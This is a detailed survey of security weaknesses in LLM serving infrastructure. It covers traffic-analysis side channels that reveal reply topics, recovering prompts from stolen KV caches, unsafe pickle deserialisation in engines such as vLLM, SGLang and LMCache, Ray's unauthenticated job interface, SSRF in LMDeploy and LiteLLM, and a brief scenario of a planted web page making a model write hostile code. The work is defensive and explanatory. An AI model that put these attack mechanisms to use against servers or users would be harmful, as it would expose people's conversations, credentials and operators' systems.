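*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results. A random forest was 76.7% accurate at sorting traffic into six kinds of request, such as summarising or writing code, and 97.7% accurate at identifying which of ten models had replied. The researchers ran all ten models on their own server, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well the fixes on commercial services work.

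### Rare topics and false alarms

Nearly half the conversations in the Whisper Leak experiment were about money laundering. On a real network, almost none would be. Suppose there are $N$ other conversations for each one on the target topic, and the classifier catches a share $r$ of the target conversations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others. The share of alarms that are correct, its *precision*, is

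$$\frac{r}{r + Nf}$$

If there are 10,000 other conversations for each target conversation, a classifier that catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about 111 false alarms for every correct one.

At this ratio, McDonald and Bar Or project 100% precision for 17 models if the attacker accepts catching only 5% to 20% of the target conversations. They probably tested too few unrelated questions to support this. Their figures are consistent with a test set of about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. With one false alarm in a set that size, an attacker who catches half the targets would have a precision of 10.5%, the value they list for OpenAI's o1-mini. With no false alarms, the calculated precision is 100%, but the classifier's underlying false-alarm rate could still be up to about 0.13%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, only 1.5% of the alarms would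 be correct for an attacker who catches 20% of the targets. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively.

An observer who already suspects someone has better odds. If that person asks about the topic once for every 100 other conversations, the same error rates give a precision of 61%, and repeated alarms would strengthen the suspicion.

### Recovering the text

Recovering the text of a reply is much harder than recognising its topic. If each packet carries one token, the packet's size reveals the token's length in characters. DeepSeek's tokenizer splits "severability" into "sever" and "ability", so an observer sees a token of length 5 followed by one of length 7, but many other pairs of tokens have those lengths.

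In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues trained a language model to turn sequences of token lengths into likely sentences. The model used neighbouring sentences as context and learned the target assistant's style from examples. On traffic from ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot, they reconstructed 29% of replies and inferred the topic of 55%. Providers have since padded packets or put several tokens in each one. *SkillWatermark* (2026) describes the original attack as ineffective under current conditions.

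Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, tried to recover both prompts and replies despite such defences. Their attacker first sends thousands of questions to the same application and records the traffic. The attacker then finds the recorded conversations whose traffic best matches the victim's, and uses a language model to write text that resembles those conversations and fits the observed lengths.

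They report an average success rate of 95%, but they count a conversation as recovered if it is at least 50% similar to the original, a threshold they took from Weiss and colleagues. In the medical test, the prompts were so alike that the recorded examples already scored 0.94 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is identical. The full attack raised this to at most 0.96. In a test on legal clauses with DeepSeek's own chatbot, which had no padding, the attack added much more, raising the character-level similarity of the replies from 0.42 to 0.90.

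One drafting method lets ordinary users extract stored text without watching anyone's network. The method copies drafts from a store of documents or earlier conversations, so any drafted words that the main model accepts must be in the store. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 conversations by watching which parts of their own replies arrived in groups. An operator can prevent this by drafting only from public text.

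### What providers have fixed

Cloudflare, which passes traffic to many models, added random padding in 2024 after the token-length attack. After the Whisper Leak disclosure, OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft's Azure in October. Other providers declined to deploy fixes or didn't respond.

A provider's fix protects only its own connection. Many companies build a chatbot on a provider's API and stream the reply to the user from their own server, often one token at a time. By watching traffic from the GPT-4o API, Zhang, Wu and colleagues identified which of ten medical topics a conversation concerned in 73% of cases. The rate was 92% for a chatbot built on a GPT API with a common open-source web framework. The API grouped tokens, but the chatbot separated them again, so the application has to pad or group its own traffic.

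### Padding, grouping and slowing down

Wei and colleagues tested their defences on recognising one of 50 questions, where guessing would score 2%. McDonald and Bar Or tested theirs on the money-laundering topic with GPT-4o mini, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Defence | Cost | Attack before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pad the text in each packet to 1,024 bytes | 230 times as many bytes of text | 50 questions: up to 100% → 2% |
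| Add up to 48 random bytes | About 5 to 8 times as many bytes of text | 50 questions: 100% → 27% for the most exposed drafting method, near 2% for two others |
| Random padding deployed on Azure | Not reported | Topic: 97.5% → 92.9% |
| Group the tokens of 20 passes | Text appears a twentieth as often | 50 questions: 100% → 52% for the most exposed method, 49% → 11% for a small draft model |
| Group five tokens | Text appears about a fifth as often | Topic: 98.2% → 94.8% |
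| Insert dummy packets | 2 to 3 times the traffic | Topic: 98.1% → 93.3% |

The overhead of constant padding looks prohibitive only if the formatting data around each token is left out. Carlini and Nasr found about 150 bytes of this data per token in Claude's stream. When it is included, padding makes a packet about 7.6 times as large, and a 500-token reply sent one token at a time takes about 590 KB. A phone can download that easily, but the extra bandwidth would be a noticeable expense for a provider with millions of users. Constant padding also hides only the packets' sizes, not their timing.

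The weaker defences lower the attack's topic score by only about 3 to 5 points, but that may be enough against mass surveillance. Before any fix, the attack scored 90.1% against GPT-4o on Azure, but its projected precision was only about 1% with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the target topic. McDonald and Bar Or think random padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques. Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried, but grouping was unusually ineffective for GPT-4o mini.

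Random delays hide timing but leave packet sizes unchanged, and they make users wait longer. When Wei and colleagues simulated the irregular timing of a busy server, the timing attack's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 6.4%, while the packet-size attack's accuracy stayed at 77.6%. Sending equal packets at fixed intervals would hide both signals, but predictable text could no longer arrive early.

Switching speculation off sacrifices a two- to fivefold speedup, according to an estimate cited by Wei and colleagues. It removes the burst pattern but not the token lengths, which can still reveal a lot. On the GPT-4o API, an attack using bursts alone was 11% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing, but adding text lengths raised its accuracy to the 73% reported above. An operator who needs stronger protection can stop streaming and send each reply whole. The user then sees nothing until the reply is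 finished, and an observer can still learn its approximate length.

### When the checking code fails

Speculative decoding also complicates the engine, which creates a risk to availability. *Speedbumps* (2026) studies inputs that slow replies by making drafting less efficient, but software errors can do far more damage.

*CVE-2026-54234*, published in the US National Vulnerability Database in July 2026, describes a flaw in how vLLM drew the recovered token after rejecting a draft token. In a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the IDs run from 0 to $V-1$, but the code could return $V$. The engine turned this invalid ID into −1 and passed it back to the drafting step as though it were part of the text. When the model later tried to process it, the GPU reported an error and the engine worker crashed.

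Every request on that worker failed, and the service stayed down for all its clients until the worker was restarted. A particular combination of valid requests was enough to cause this, without the sustained traffic it takes to fill a server's memory, so checking that each request was well formed would not have stopped it. The flaw didn't expose anyone's text. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* rates the severity 7.5 out of 10 and advises operators to let only trusted clients reach the affected interface, though a customer with access could still crash the worker. Version 0.24.0 fixes the flaw.

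vLLM had already fixed a similar problem in version 0.20.0. According to GCVE's *GHSA-83vm-p52w-f9pw* (2026), one speculative method returned its results in the wrong shape, and a single request with an ordinary sampling option could crash the engine. Operators who can't upgrade can avoid that flaw by choosing another drafting method. Switching speculation off altogether should avoid both, at the cost of slower replies.

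## Traffic between the machines of a cluster

Machines in a cluster often send users' conversations to each other without encryption, whereas an eavesdropper on a user's connection can only analyze the size and timing of encrypted packets. Some of the other messages between these machines contain instructions for what a machine should run.

### Why one model needs several machines

A model with 70 billion parameters of 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB, which is too much for one 80 GB accelerator. Engines split such a model in two main ways.

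*Tensor parallelism* splits every layer. Each accelerator multiplies by its own share of the layer's weights, and the accelerators then add up their partial results before going on. Llama's 70B models have 80 layers and represent a token inside the model as 8,192 numbers. With two such additions per layer, each accelerator contributes

$$80 \times 2 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 2.5 \text{ MiB per token}$$

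and has to stop 160 times per pass to wait for the others. Operators prefer to keep this traffic inside one machine, where the links are fastest, but very large models don't fit there.

*Pipeline parallelism* gives each machine a group of consecutive layers. One machine could run the first 40 layers and send its results, 16 KiB per token, to a second machine that runs the rest. The 100,000-token contract would send about 1.6 GB over that link. Mixture-of-experts models can also keep their experts on different machines and send each token to the machines that hold the experts selected for it.

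*Disaggregated serving* runs prefill and decode on separate machines, so the operator can choose the number and type of machines for each phase, and a long prefill no longer delays other users' next tokens. But the KV cache has to cross the network before the reply can continue. For the contract on the 8B model, the cache is 13.1 GB, which takes at least 0.26 seconds to send over a link of 400 gigabits per second.

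A shared KV-cache store lets each engine reuse what the others have computed. The open-source software LMCache connects engines such as vLLM and SGLang to these stores. The Linux Foundation's *Valkey 9.2 Lowers Cost of AI Workloads On Existing Infrastructure* (2026) announces a distributed cache that works through LMCache, and claims it cuts inference costs by up to 40% and time to first token by up to 80%. These are the project's own best-case figures, but they explain why operators want one cache for a whole fleet.

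A cluster also needs software to start these processes. Kubernetes starts containers, gives them credentials and replaces those that fail. Ray, an open-source framework from the company Anyscale, spreads Python programs over many machines, and vLLM can use it to run one engine across several of them.

| Link | What crosses it | Who can usually send on it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway or router to engine | Prompts, settings and replies | Any machine that can reach the engine's HTTP port, sometimes with an internal key |
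| Between parts of one model | Partial results and control messages | Any process that can join the group |
| Prefill to decode | KV cache, and notices that memory can be freed | Any machine that can pose as a peer |
| Engine to shared store | KV blocks and their hashes | Any machine that can connect, unless the store has a login |
| Orchestrator to workers | Programs to run, container images and credentials | In Kubernetes, holders of suitable credentials; in Ray by default, anyone who can reach the job interface |

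### An isolated network as the only barrier

vLLM's *Security* page describes all communication between machines as "insecure by default" and tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network. This covers KV-cache transfers as well as the traffic between parts of a model. Much of that traffic goes through the distributed features of PyTorch, the library on which vLLM is built. PyTorch sends these messages unencrypted, accepts connections from anywhere and has no authorisation step, which its developers left out for performance reasons.

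The performance argument is reasonable for partial results, because a check at each of 160 exchanges would slow down every token. It is weaker for control messages, because they are small and much less frequent, and a machine could check the other machine's identity once, when the connection opens.

Relying on a private network for protection also requires the software to listen only on that network, and vLLM didn't always do so. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes a KV-transfer service that could run code sent by an attacker. The operator could give the service a private address, and vLLM's developers meant it to listen only there. But PyTorch made one component listen on every network interface, including any that faced the internet, so an operator who followed the instructions could still leave the service open. The vLLM project warns that PyTorch can open such a port even when the engine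 runs on a single machine, and recommends a firewall that blocks everything except the API.

An attacker may also get code running inside the perimeter. vLLM has an optional tool that runs model-written Python in a container, which uses the host's network settings by default. If a planted web page causes the model to write hostile code, that code may be able to reach internal ports that the firewall hides from the internet. From there it can also bypass the gateway, because vLLM's own API key protects only some of the addresses on its HTTP server.

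### Messages that run code

Engines send each other Python objects, such as a request with its settings. A program has to serialise an object before sending it over a network, and the quickest way to do this in Python is the built-in format *pickle*. Pickle can represent almost any object because it stores instructions for rebuilding it, which can include function calls. The receiver carries out these instructions as it decodes the message, so if an attacker wrote them, it runs the attacker's code.

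This is *unsafe deserialisation*, and checking the decoded message doesn't prevent it. LMDeploy, an engine that supports disaggregated serving, checked that each message from a peer was a valid notice to free cache memory. But according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, it did so only after decoding the message, when any hostile code had already run.

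Many engines move such objects with ZeroMQ, a messaging library that doesn't authenticate senders by default. Its Python version has a function that receives and unpickles a message in one call. In 2024 the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack, software for building applications on Llama models, used this function on an unauthenticated network socket. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes how Oligo then found nearly identical code in other projects.

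Developers had copied the vulnerable code between projects. SGLang's vulnerable file opens with a comment saying it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed from both for its Max Server. Lumelsky calls the pattern *ShadowMQ*. The table shows how each project had responded by November 2025.

| Software | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format |
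| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| Nvidia TensorRT-LLM | Added an HMAC (a keyed hash) to each message |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with MessagePack, a compact data format |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve (research software) | None |

Lumelsky counts vLLM among the projects that fixed the flaw, but the flaw remained in vLLM's old engine. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, vLLM's developers decided not to fix it there because the change would have been invasive and few people were likely to use the affected set-up. In that set-up, secondary machines unpickled whatever the primary machine sent them, so an attacker who took over the primary could take over all the others.

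The HMAC has a similar limit. It lets receivers reject messages from senders without the secret, but a compromised machine that holds the secret can still sign a hostile message. JSON and MessagePack remove the danger because they carry only data, not function calls.

The severity of these flaws depends on who can reach the socket. The Hacker News (2025) lists two severity scores for the Llama flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet and says that some clearly belonged to production inference servers. Many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, though, so the total is a poor measure of how many LLM systems are exposed. Oligo, which sells a product that detects such attacks, demonstrated code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but reported no ShadowMQ attack on a real operator.

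The same pattern appeared in LMDeploy before version 0.16.0, in LightLLM's prefill–decode mode (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26220*, 2026), and in two more parts of SGLang. One of the SGLang components handled image and video generation (Averlon's *CVE-2026-3059*), and the other kept backups for models whose experts run on different machines (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890*, 2026). vLLM had already removed a similar flaw from its connection to Mooncake, a system for distributing KV caches (OSV's *CVE-2025-29783*, 2025). Most of these components exist only because the model or its cache is spread over several machines, and each new way of spreading them has needed a new channel.

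### The LMCache flaw of October 2026

On 7 October 2026 JFrog disclosed the same kind of flaw in LMCache (CVE-2026-105192). The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. In LMCache's *multiprocess mode*, the cache runs as a separate server, and engine workers connect to it over ZeroMQ to register and share cached data. The server requires no login. It unpickled part of one type of message while still reading it, before checking its type, so a single message could run commands on the server.

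Version 0.3.9 introduced the flaw in October 2025, a month before Oligo published its warning about this combination, and the flaw remained for a year.

By default, the server accepts connections only from its own machine, and LMCache running inside a single vLLM process doesn't open the port. JFrog's severity score of 9.8 applies to servers that other machines can reach. But sharing a cache between machines is a main reason to run a separate server, and LMCache's example for Kubernetes configured it to listen on every network interface. The official container images also ran it as root, the account with full permissions inside the container.

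No fixed version was available when JFrog published, but OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a vulnerability-database entry from 16 October, gives 0.5.6 as the first safe version. That version replaces pickle with a MessagePack format that accepts only listed types. The example deployments now listen only on the local machine, and the containers no longer run as root. The new version also changes the message format, so operators probably have to upgrade the cache server and its workers together.

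OffSeq's description, which is partly machine-written, doesn't list a login among the changes. If the port still doesn't require one, a machine that can reach it can no longer run code this way but may still be able to send ordinary cache requests. On 6 October, a GitHub user had claimed that LMCache let anyone read different tenants' cached data without authentication. LMCache's maintainers had not confirmed this claim or any of five others from the same account when The Hacker News wrote about them.

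Avoiding pickle doesn't make an internal port safe either. llama.cpp, an engine written mainly in C++, has an optional server that spreads a model over several machines. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes how this server skipped a size check and wrote data outside the memory it was supposed to use. An unauthenticated attacker could crash the server or run code on it. Build b12658 fixes this, but requiring a login would have kept strangers from reaching the faulty code.

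### Ray, and whether a missing login is a flaw

In the LMCache and ShadowMQ cases, the attacker's code ran because of a mistake, whereas Ray's job interface is meant to run users' programs on the cluster. For years Ray didn't authenticate those users, so anyone who could reach the interface could run any code there.

In 2023 security researchers reported this as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale disputed the report, arguing that Ray is meant for a strictly controlled network, as the documentation states, and that exposing it is a deployment error by the operator. This argument has some merit, because everyone who may legitimately submit a job can already run arbitrary code, so the interface gives nobody more power than its designers intended. A database without a password on a private network relies on the network for protection in much the same way.

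The opposing argument is that, in practice, operators follow examples, open a port to reach the dashboard from home, or assume that a cloud firewall covers it. Many security scanners also leave out disputed vulnerabilities, so an operator who relied on one of those scanners would have received no warning.

In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had been using the interface since at least September 2023, in a campaign it named *ShadowRay*, and that it had found hundreds of compromised clusters. The attackers mainly installed cryptocurrency miners, which are profitable when someone else pays for the accelerators. The clusters also held database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for cloud accounts, OpenAI and Hugging Face.

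In November 2025, Oligo described a second campaign, in which attackers used Ray's scheduling features to spread from one machine to others. It counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. The number of compromised servers must be smaller, but the count is still hard to reconcile with the view that documentation is enough.

Ray added token authentication in late 2025, but operators have to turn it on. The performance argument for PyTorch's open links hardly applies here, because a cluster receives far fewer jobs than LLM tokens and could authenticate each job without a noticeable delay. Each incident can fairly be called a "deployment error", but running code for strangers by default is a poor design for such widely installed software.

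### Reading a prompt from its tensors

Anyone who intercepts a KV cache and has the same model can turn its gigabytes of numbers back into words, so the numbers are not anonymous.

The first layer shows why. Before any attention takes place, the model looks up a token's embedding $e(x)$, rescales it, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the value vector:

$$v = W_V\,\mathrm{norm}(e(x))$$

A token's first-layer value doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt or on the token's position, so every occurrence of "tenant" has the same value, apart from rounding. Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 possible tokens, and each first-layer value takes 2 KiB, so a table of all of them takes about 263 MB. An attacker with that table can recover the text from a stolen cache by looking up each first-layer value.

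In deeper layers, each vector also depends on the tokens before it, so a fixed table no longer works. But an attacker who knows the beginning of the text can run the model on it with each plausible next token, see which one produces the stolen vector, add that token to the known text, and repeat. Unlike a timing attack, this compares thousands of numbers for each guess, and the attacker can do it offline, where no rate limit applies.

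Luo, Shao and colleagues studied these risks in *Shadow in the Cache*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in 2026. They assume that the attacker has obtained the KV data, for example from an unencrypted transfer or a compromised store, and can run the model. They tried three attacks:

- *Inversion* undoes the matrix multiplication. This works directly only when the matrix keeps as many numbers as it receives, as in many older models. Llama-3.1-8B reduces 4,096 numbers to 1,024, so its matrix has no inverse.
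- *Collision* guesses tokens and compares the tensors, as described above. It applies to more models than inversion and was more effective.
- *Injection* appends an instruction to the stolen cache, such as a request to repeat the earlier text, and lets the model continue from there.

They recovered private input from the cache in this way, but the attacker must be able to run the model. Anyone can do that when the weights are available to download. For a proprietary model, the attacker would also have to steal the weights, or at least get the serving system to run the model on the stolen cache. A worker in the same cluster already has the weights and can run the model on the cache.

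Ordinary encryption would protect the data between machines, but encrypting this much data can be slow. If one processor core encrypts 5 GB per second (an illustrative figure), the contract's 13.1 GB takes 2.6 seconds, whereas an H100 at its peak rate could recompute the tensors in 1.6 seconds. Spreading the encryption over many cores or moving it to the network card reduces the time, but the operator has to pay for that hardware.

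Luo, Shao and colleagues propose *KV-Cloak*, a scheme that needs less computation. It disguises the tensors by multiplying them by secret matrices, which it can reverse exactly, and merges much of the extra arithmetic into calculations the model already performs. They report that their attacks recovered only noise from the disguised tensors, and that the model lost virtually no accuracy and ran with little added delay. KV-Cloak has had far less scrutiny than standard encryption, and an attacker who controls the engine can presumably take the secret matrices from its memory. It is most useful for caches in transit or on someone else's storage.

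### Changing tensors in a shared store

An attacker who can write to a shared store could change other users' answers much as Wu, Ying and colleagues did with colliding prompts, but without a collision. The engine uses a block's hash to find its tensors and doesn't check that they came from the right tokens, so the attacker can replace the tensors and leave the hash unchanged. Even SHA-256 doesn't prevent this, because the attack doesn't rely on a weak hash. Every engine that uses the store would load the false block for any matching prompt until the store evicts it.

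If the hash is weak, an attacker may also not need to write to the store directly. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3480* (2026) reports that LMCache up to version 0.4.6 reduced each image's fingerprint to 16 bits, which leaves only 65,536 possible values.

The machine that computed a block can attach an HMAC that covers the hash, the tensors and the model version. Other machines can detect replaced tensors by verifying the HMAC before they load the block. This requires reading every byte once more, but the overhead is similar to that of encryption, and common encryption modes already include such a check. As with TensorRT-LLM's messages, a compromised worker that holds the secret can sign false blocks. A separate secret for each trust domain limits the damage to the domains that worker serves.

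### What one compromised worker gives an attacker

An attacker who can run code on one worker can read its users' prompts, because the engine has to hold them in memory in a usable form to answer them. The KV cache of the 40 GiB engine in the earlier example can represent about 1.3 million characters of English, from all the users it has recently served. Cache salts don't protect any of this, because the engine's own process can read every block. The attacker can also read new prompts as they arrive, or alter the replies.

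The model weights are also exposed. At one gigabit per second, copying the 16 GB of an 8B model out of the cluster takes about two minutes, and copying a 140 GB model takes about 19. An operator that serves an open model loses nothing this way, but for a company that spent months training its own, this may be the most expensive theft on the list.

A worker may also hold credentials, such as a token for the storage that contains the model files, a password for the shared KV store, and a Kubernetes *service account*, which is an identity for a program rather than a person. If that account is allowed to start containers or read other programs' secrets, the attacker no longer needs a flaw in any engine to reach the remaining machines. The tokens and keys that Oligo found on ShadowRay's victims show that such credentials end up on AI clusters.

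Even if the account has few privileges, the attacker can still use the links in the table above. In vLLM's old engine, an attacker who controlled the primary machine could run code on the others. An open KV store would let one worker read blocks from every engine, including engines that serve other customers.

### What each protection would stop

Operators have four ordinary defences, which fail in different places:

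| Defence | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Network segmentation | Connections from the internet and from unrelated machines | Code already running inside the segment |
| Mutual authentication, in which both ends prove their identity | Strangers inside the segment; with encryption, eavesdroppers too | A compromised worker with valid credentials |
| Safe message formats | Messages that run code through deserialisation | Memory errors, and valid requests from the wrong sender |
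| Narrow service accounts and no root access | Moving on to storage, secrets and the orchestrator | Reading the prompts and weights on the same worker |

Segmentation is the cheapest of these defenses and would have stopped most of ShadowRay's break-ins, since the attackers came in from the internet. It is also the one that a single wrong setting can undo, as with the PyTorch port and LMCache's Kubernetes example. JFrog similarly warns that a firewall in front of an unpatched LMCache server lowers the risk, but that any machine that can still connect can run code on the server.

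Mutual authentication covers that gap but adds administrative work. Every worker needs a certificate or key, the operator has to replace them regularly, and machines that start and stop by the hour need new ones automatically. Checking identities adds little delay if a service does it only when connections open, but encrypting the traffic between parts of one model delays every token. An operator could reasonably authenticate and encrypt job submission, control messages and KV transfers, while keeping the fastest links on a physically separate network.

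Safe message formats add almost no runtime overhead, but only an engine's developers can replace pickle with one. Operators can't make this change through configuration, so they have to watch for updates to every component that opens a port.

Outbound rules deserve more attention than they usually get. A worker needs to connect to the router, its peers and its storage, and seldom to anything else. If the network blocks other outgoing connections, an attacker who gets in will find it much harder to send 140 GB of weights to a server abroad or to connect a cryptocurrency miner to its pool.

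None of this protects the prompts on a compromised worker, because the engine needs them in readable form while it computes. The operator can reduce the number of prompts exposed by giving each trust domain its own workers, which leaves some capacity idle, or can use *confidential computing*, in which hardware encrypts a running program's memory so that the rest of the machine cannot read it. This encryption does not stop an attacker whose code runs inside the engine, because that code is part of the protected program.

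## Flaws in request parsing, model loading and gateways, and their exploitation

An ordinary API request can let an attacker run code inside an engine, without access to the cluster's internal ports, if it carries data that the engine handles wrongly. Plain text offers little opportunity for this because the server only reads a string and splits it into tokens. But customers also want to send images and vectors they have computed themselves, and to use newly published models. Each of these features needs another parser, which is code that reads a file or message and works out its structure.

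### Images, vectors and model files

vLLM passes images to general-purpose libraries that can decode many formats. A flaw in this arrangement, CVE-2026-22778, affected versions from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1 and combined two mistakes. According to NVD, when a client sent an invalid image, the imaging library raised an error and vLLM returned the error message to the client. The message contained a memory address.

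Operating systems load programs at random addresses, so an attacker who can overwrite part of a server's memory usually doesn't know which addresses to use. The leaked address reduced the possibilities from about 4 billion to about 8. If each wrong guess crashed the server, and it took a minute to restart with a new random layout, finding the right address would take about 8,000 years on average without the leak and eight minutes with it.

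The other mistake was in a JPEG 2000 image decoder, which could write data outside the memory set aside for it. Together, the two mistakes could let a client run code on the server. vLLM's developers had treated the error message as harmless and relied on a decoder they hadn't written. Version 0.14.1 fixes the flaw, but many operators get vLLM inside another company's product and have to wait for that company to update it. NVD published its record of the flaw on 2 February 2026, and Red Hat was still adding security updates for its own products to that record on 29 June.

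*Prompt embeddings* are the vectors a model would normally look up for each token of a prompt. Some applications compute these vectors themselves and send them to the engine in place of text. vLLM accepted them as serialised PyTorch tensors and loaded them in PyTorch's restricted mode, which is meant to prevent the kind of code execution seen in the pickle attacks on cluster traffic. The engine was still vulnerable because of how it handled the tensors after loading them.

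*Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2025) describes CVE-2025-62164, a flaw in how vLLM handles sparse tensors. A sparse tensor lists only its non-zero numbers, each with its position. vLLM reserves memory for the full tensor and writes each number at the position given. If the full tensor has room for 1,000 numbers and the list includes one for position 50,000, vLLM writes far outside the reserved memory. PyTorch used to check the positions, but version 2.8.0 turned the check off by default, and vLLM had no check of its own. A client could therefore send a malformed tensor to crash the server and possibly run code on it.

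vLLM loaded tensors from strangers, and its safety depended on a default that another project could change. Skipping the check does little harm to researchers who load tensors from their own experiments. Underhill recommends installing the patched version of vLLM and turning PyTorch's check back on.

Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own machine, accepts uploaded model files in the GGUF format and can convert them to a more compact form. Each file records where its tensors begin and how large they are. Versions before 0.17.1 did not check these figures against the data in the file. If a tensor's recorded size was larger than the data present, the server kept reading into the memory beyond it. Go, the language Ollama is written in, normally prevents such reads, but the conversion code used a Go package that bypasses the protection.

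CVE-2026-7482, a flaw in Ollama, could give an attacker API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations, according to The Hacker News. These pass through the server's memory, and so do source code and command output if engineers connect Ollama to coding tools. Ollama has no built-in login, so the attacker only needed to reach the server.

Version 0.17.1 came out on 25 February 2026, but its release notes didn't mention a security fix, according to NewMaxx (2026). The flaw got a CVE number on 28 April, and the data-security company Cyera published its findings on 5 May. In the 69 days between the release and Cyera's publication, operators had no public warning to upgrade, while anyone who compared the new code with the old could have worked out what had changed and why.

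### A setting that vLLM didn't always obey

A new model sometimes needs Python code that the engine doesn't include yet, so its publisher puts the code in the same public repository as the weights. Running that code gives the publisher the engine's permissions, so vLLM has a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that lets operators forbid it.

From version 0.10.1 until 0.14.0, vLLM ran some of this code without checking the setting. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* (2026) places the flaw in the step where the engine identifies the type of model it is loading. The code ran as the server started, before any customer request, so firewalls and API keys in front of the server did not prevent this. The attacker only had to influence the contents of the repository or local folder that the operator loaded.

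Version 0.14.0 fixed that step, but the same problem appeared elsewhere. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944*, the permission to run remote code was hard-coded as "true" for two model families, NemotronVL and KimiK25, so vLLM would run such code even if the operator had set the option to "false". Red Hat rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and advises operators to load only models they trust.

The setting applied throughout vLLM only if every piece of code that loads part of a model passed it on correctly, although an operator would reasonably expect it to apply everywhere. Developers write more such code whenever they add a model family, and fixing one piece doesn't fix the others. vLLM's developers could reduce the risk by sending all loading through one function that accepts only the operator's value.

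Operators can also protect themselves without relying on the setting. They can review a model's files and then copy them to their own storage, so that later changes to the public repository have no effect. They can load an unfamiliar model for the first time on a machine with no credentials or network access.

### Links that lead inside the network

Customers who ask about a picture can often send a link instead of the file, and the server fetches the link from inside the operator's network. LMDeploy, another engine, didn't check whether these links pointed to internal addresses, so a customer could make it contact machines that outsiders couldn't reach. This flaw, CVE-2026-33626, is a case of *server-side request forgery* (SSRF).

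The most valuable internal address for an attacker is often that of the cloud provider's *metadata service*, which gives programs on a rented machine temporary credentials. The older version of this service answers any simple request from the machine itself, including one that an attacker makes LMDeploy send. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) notes that the credentials on GPU machines often give access to stored models and training data, and sometimes to other cloud accounts.

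Sysdig, which sells software that detects such attacks, ran a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy on a *honeypot*, a decoy server that records what attackers do. The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub put the advisory on its main advisory page on 21 April 2026. LMDeploy's developers had published it on their project's page on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig counts from the later date because there is no easy way to search the advisories on individual project pages.

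The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. They tried to get cloud credentials, looked for databases and a second administrative interface, and tested whether the server could connect to outside systems. They also tried a command that disconnects a prefill machine from a decode machine in a disaggregated cluster, which suggests that they had some knowledge of the software. LMDeploy accepted this command without a login by default.

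Sysdig recorded one attacker using the flaw against a honeypot. The Hacker News (2026) reported this as active exploitation, which is accurate in that the attack was real, but Sysdig's report can't show how many real servers the same attacker targeted, whether anyone lost data, or whether someone attacked another server earlier.

No ready-made attack code was public, but the advisory named the faulty function and the missing check. Sysdig argues that attackers can now give such an advisory to a language model and get a working attack within hours. That is plausible, though Sysdig has no evidence that this attacker did so. An operator who installs updates once a month would have been too late whether the delay was half a day or three and a half days.

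LMDeploy 0.12.3 rejects internal addresses. Amazon's newer metadata service would also have protected the credentials, because it requires a session token and LMDeploy's image loader can't send the kind of request needed to get one. Sysdig also recommends strict outbound rules, which would stop the engine from fetching images from links. The operator would then have to make customers upload the files or use a separate machine with no credentials to fetch them.

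### What a gateway holds

An inference engine holds its users' prompts and its model's weights. A gateway that forwards requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google holds a key for each of those accounts, along with the roles and spending records of everyone who uses them. Companies install gateways partly to avoid giving these keys to every developer and application, but someone who takes over the gateway gets all the keys at once and can run up charges on every account.

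On 13 October 2026 the security company Check Point published details of two flaws in the open-source gateway LiteLLM. In CVE-2026-35029, the function that changes the gateway's configuration checked that users had logged in but not that they were administrators. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, someone with a read-only account could read files on the server, replace the administrator's credentials and run code.

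CVE-2026-59823, in LiteLLM, is another case of SSRF. A user could make the gateway send a model request, with the provider's API key attached, to a server of the user's choosing. The attacker therefore received the key directly, without having to search the internal network for something valuable as in the LMDeploy case.

ITPro calls both flaws critical, but TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives their severity scores as 8.7 (high) and 5.3 (medium). The medium score may understate the danger to a company whose provider accounts have no spending limits. But Clubic's *LiteLLM* reports that fixes for both flaws had been available since April. The October publication mainly increased the risk to operators who hadn't updated for about six months.

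LiteLLM had several other serious flaws in 2026. Dholakia and Jaffer disclosed one in the code that checks API keys in *Security Update*, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) describes another way to bypass the same kind of check. Another flaw was in a feature for testing connections to tools, which ran any command the user supplied.

| Flaw | What the attacker needed | What LiteLLM did wrong | Fixed in |
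|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any account | Let ordinary users change the configuration | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-42208 | Access to the gateway, presumably without a valid key | Let text in a request become part of a database command | 1.83.7 |
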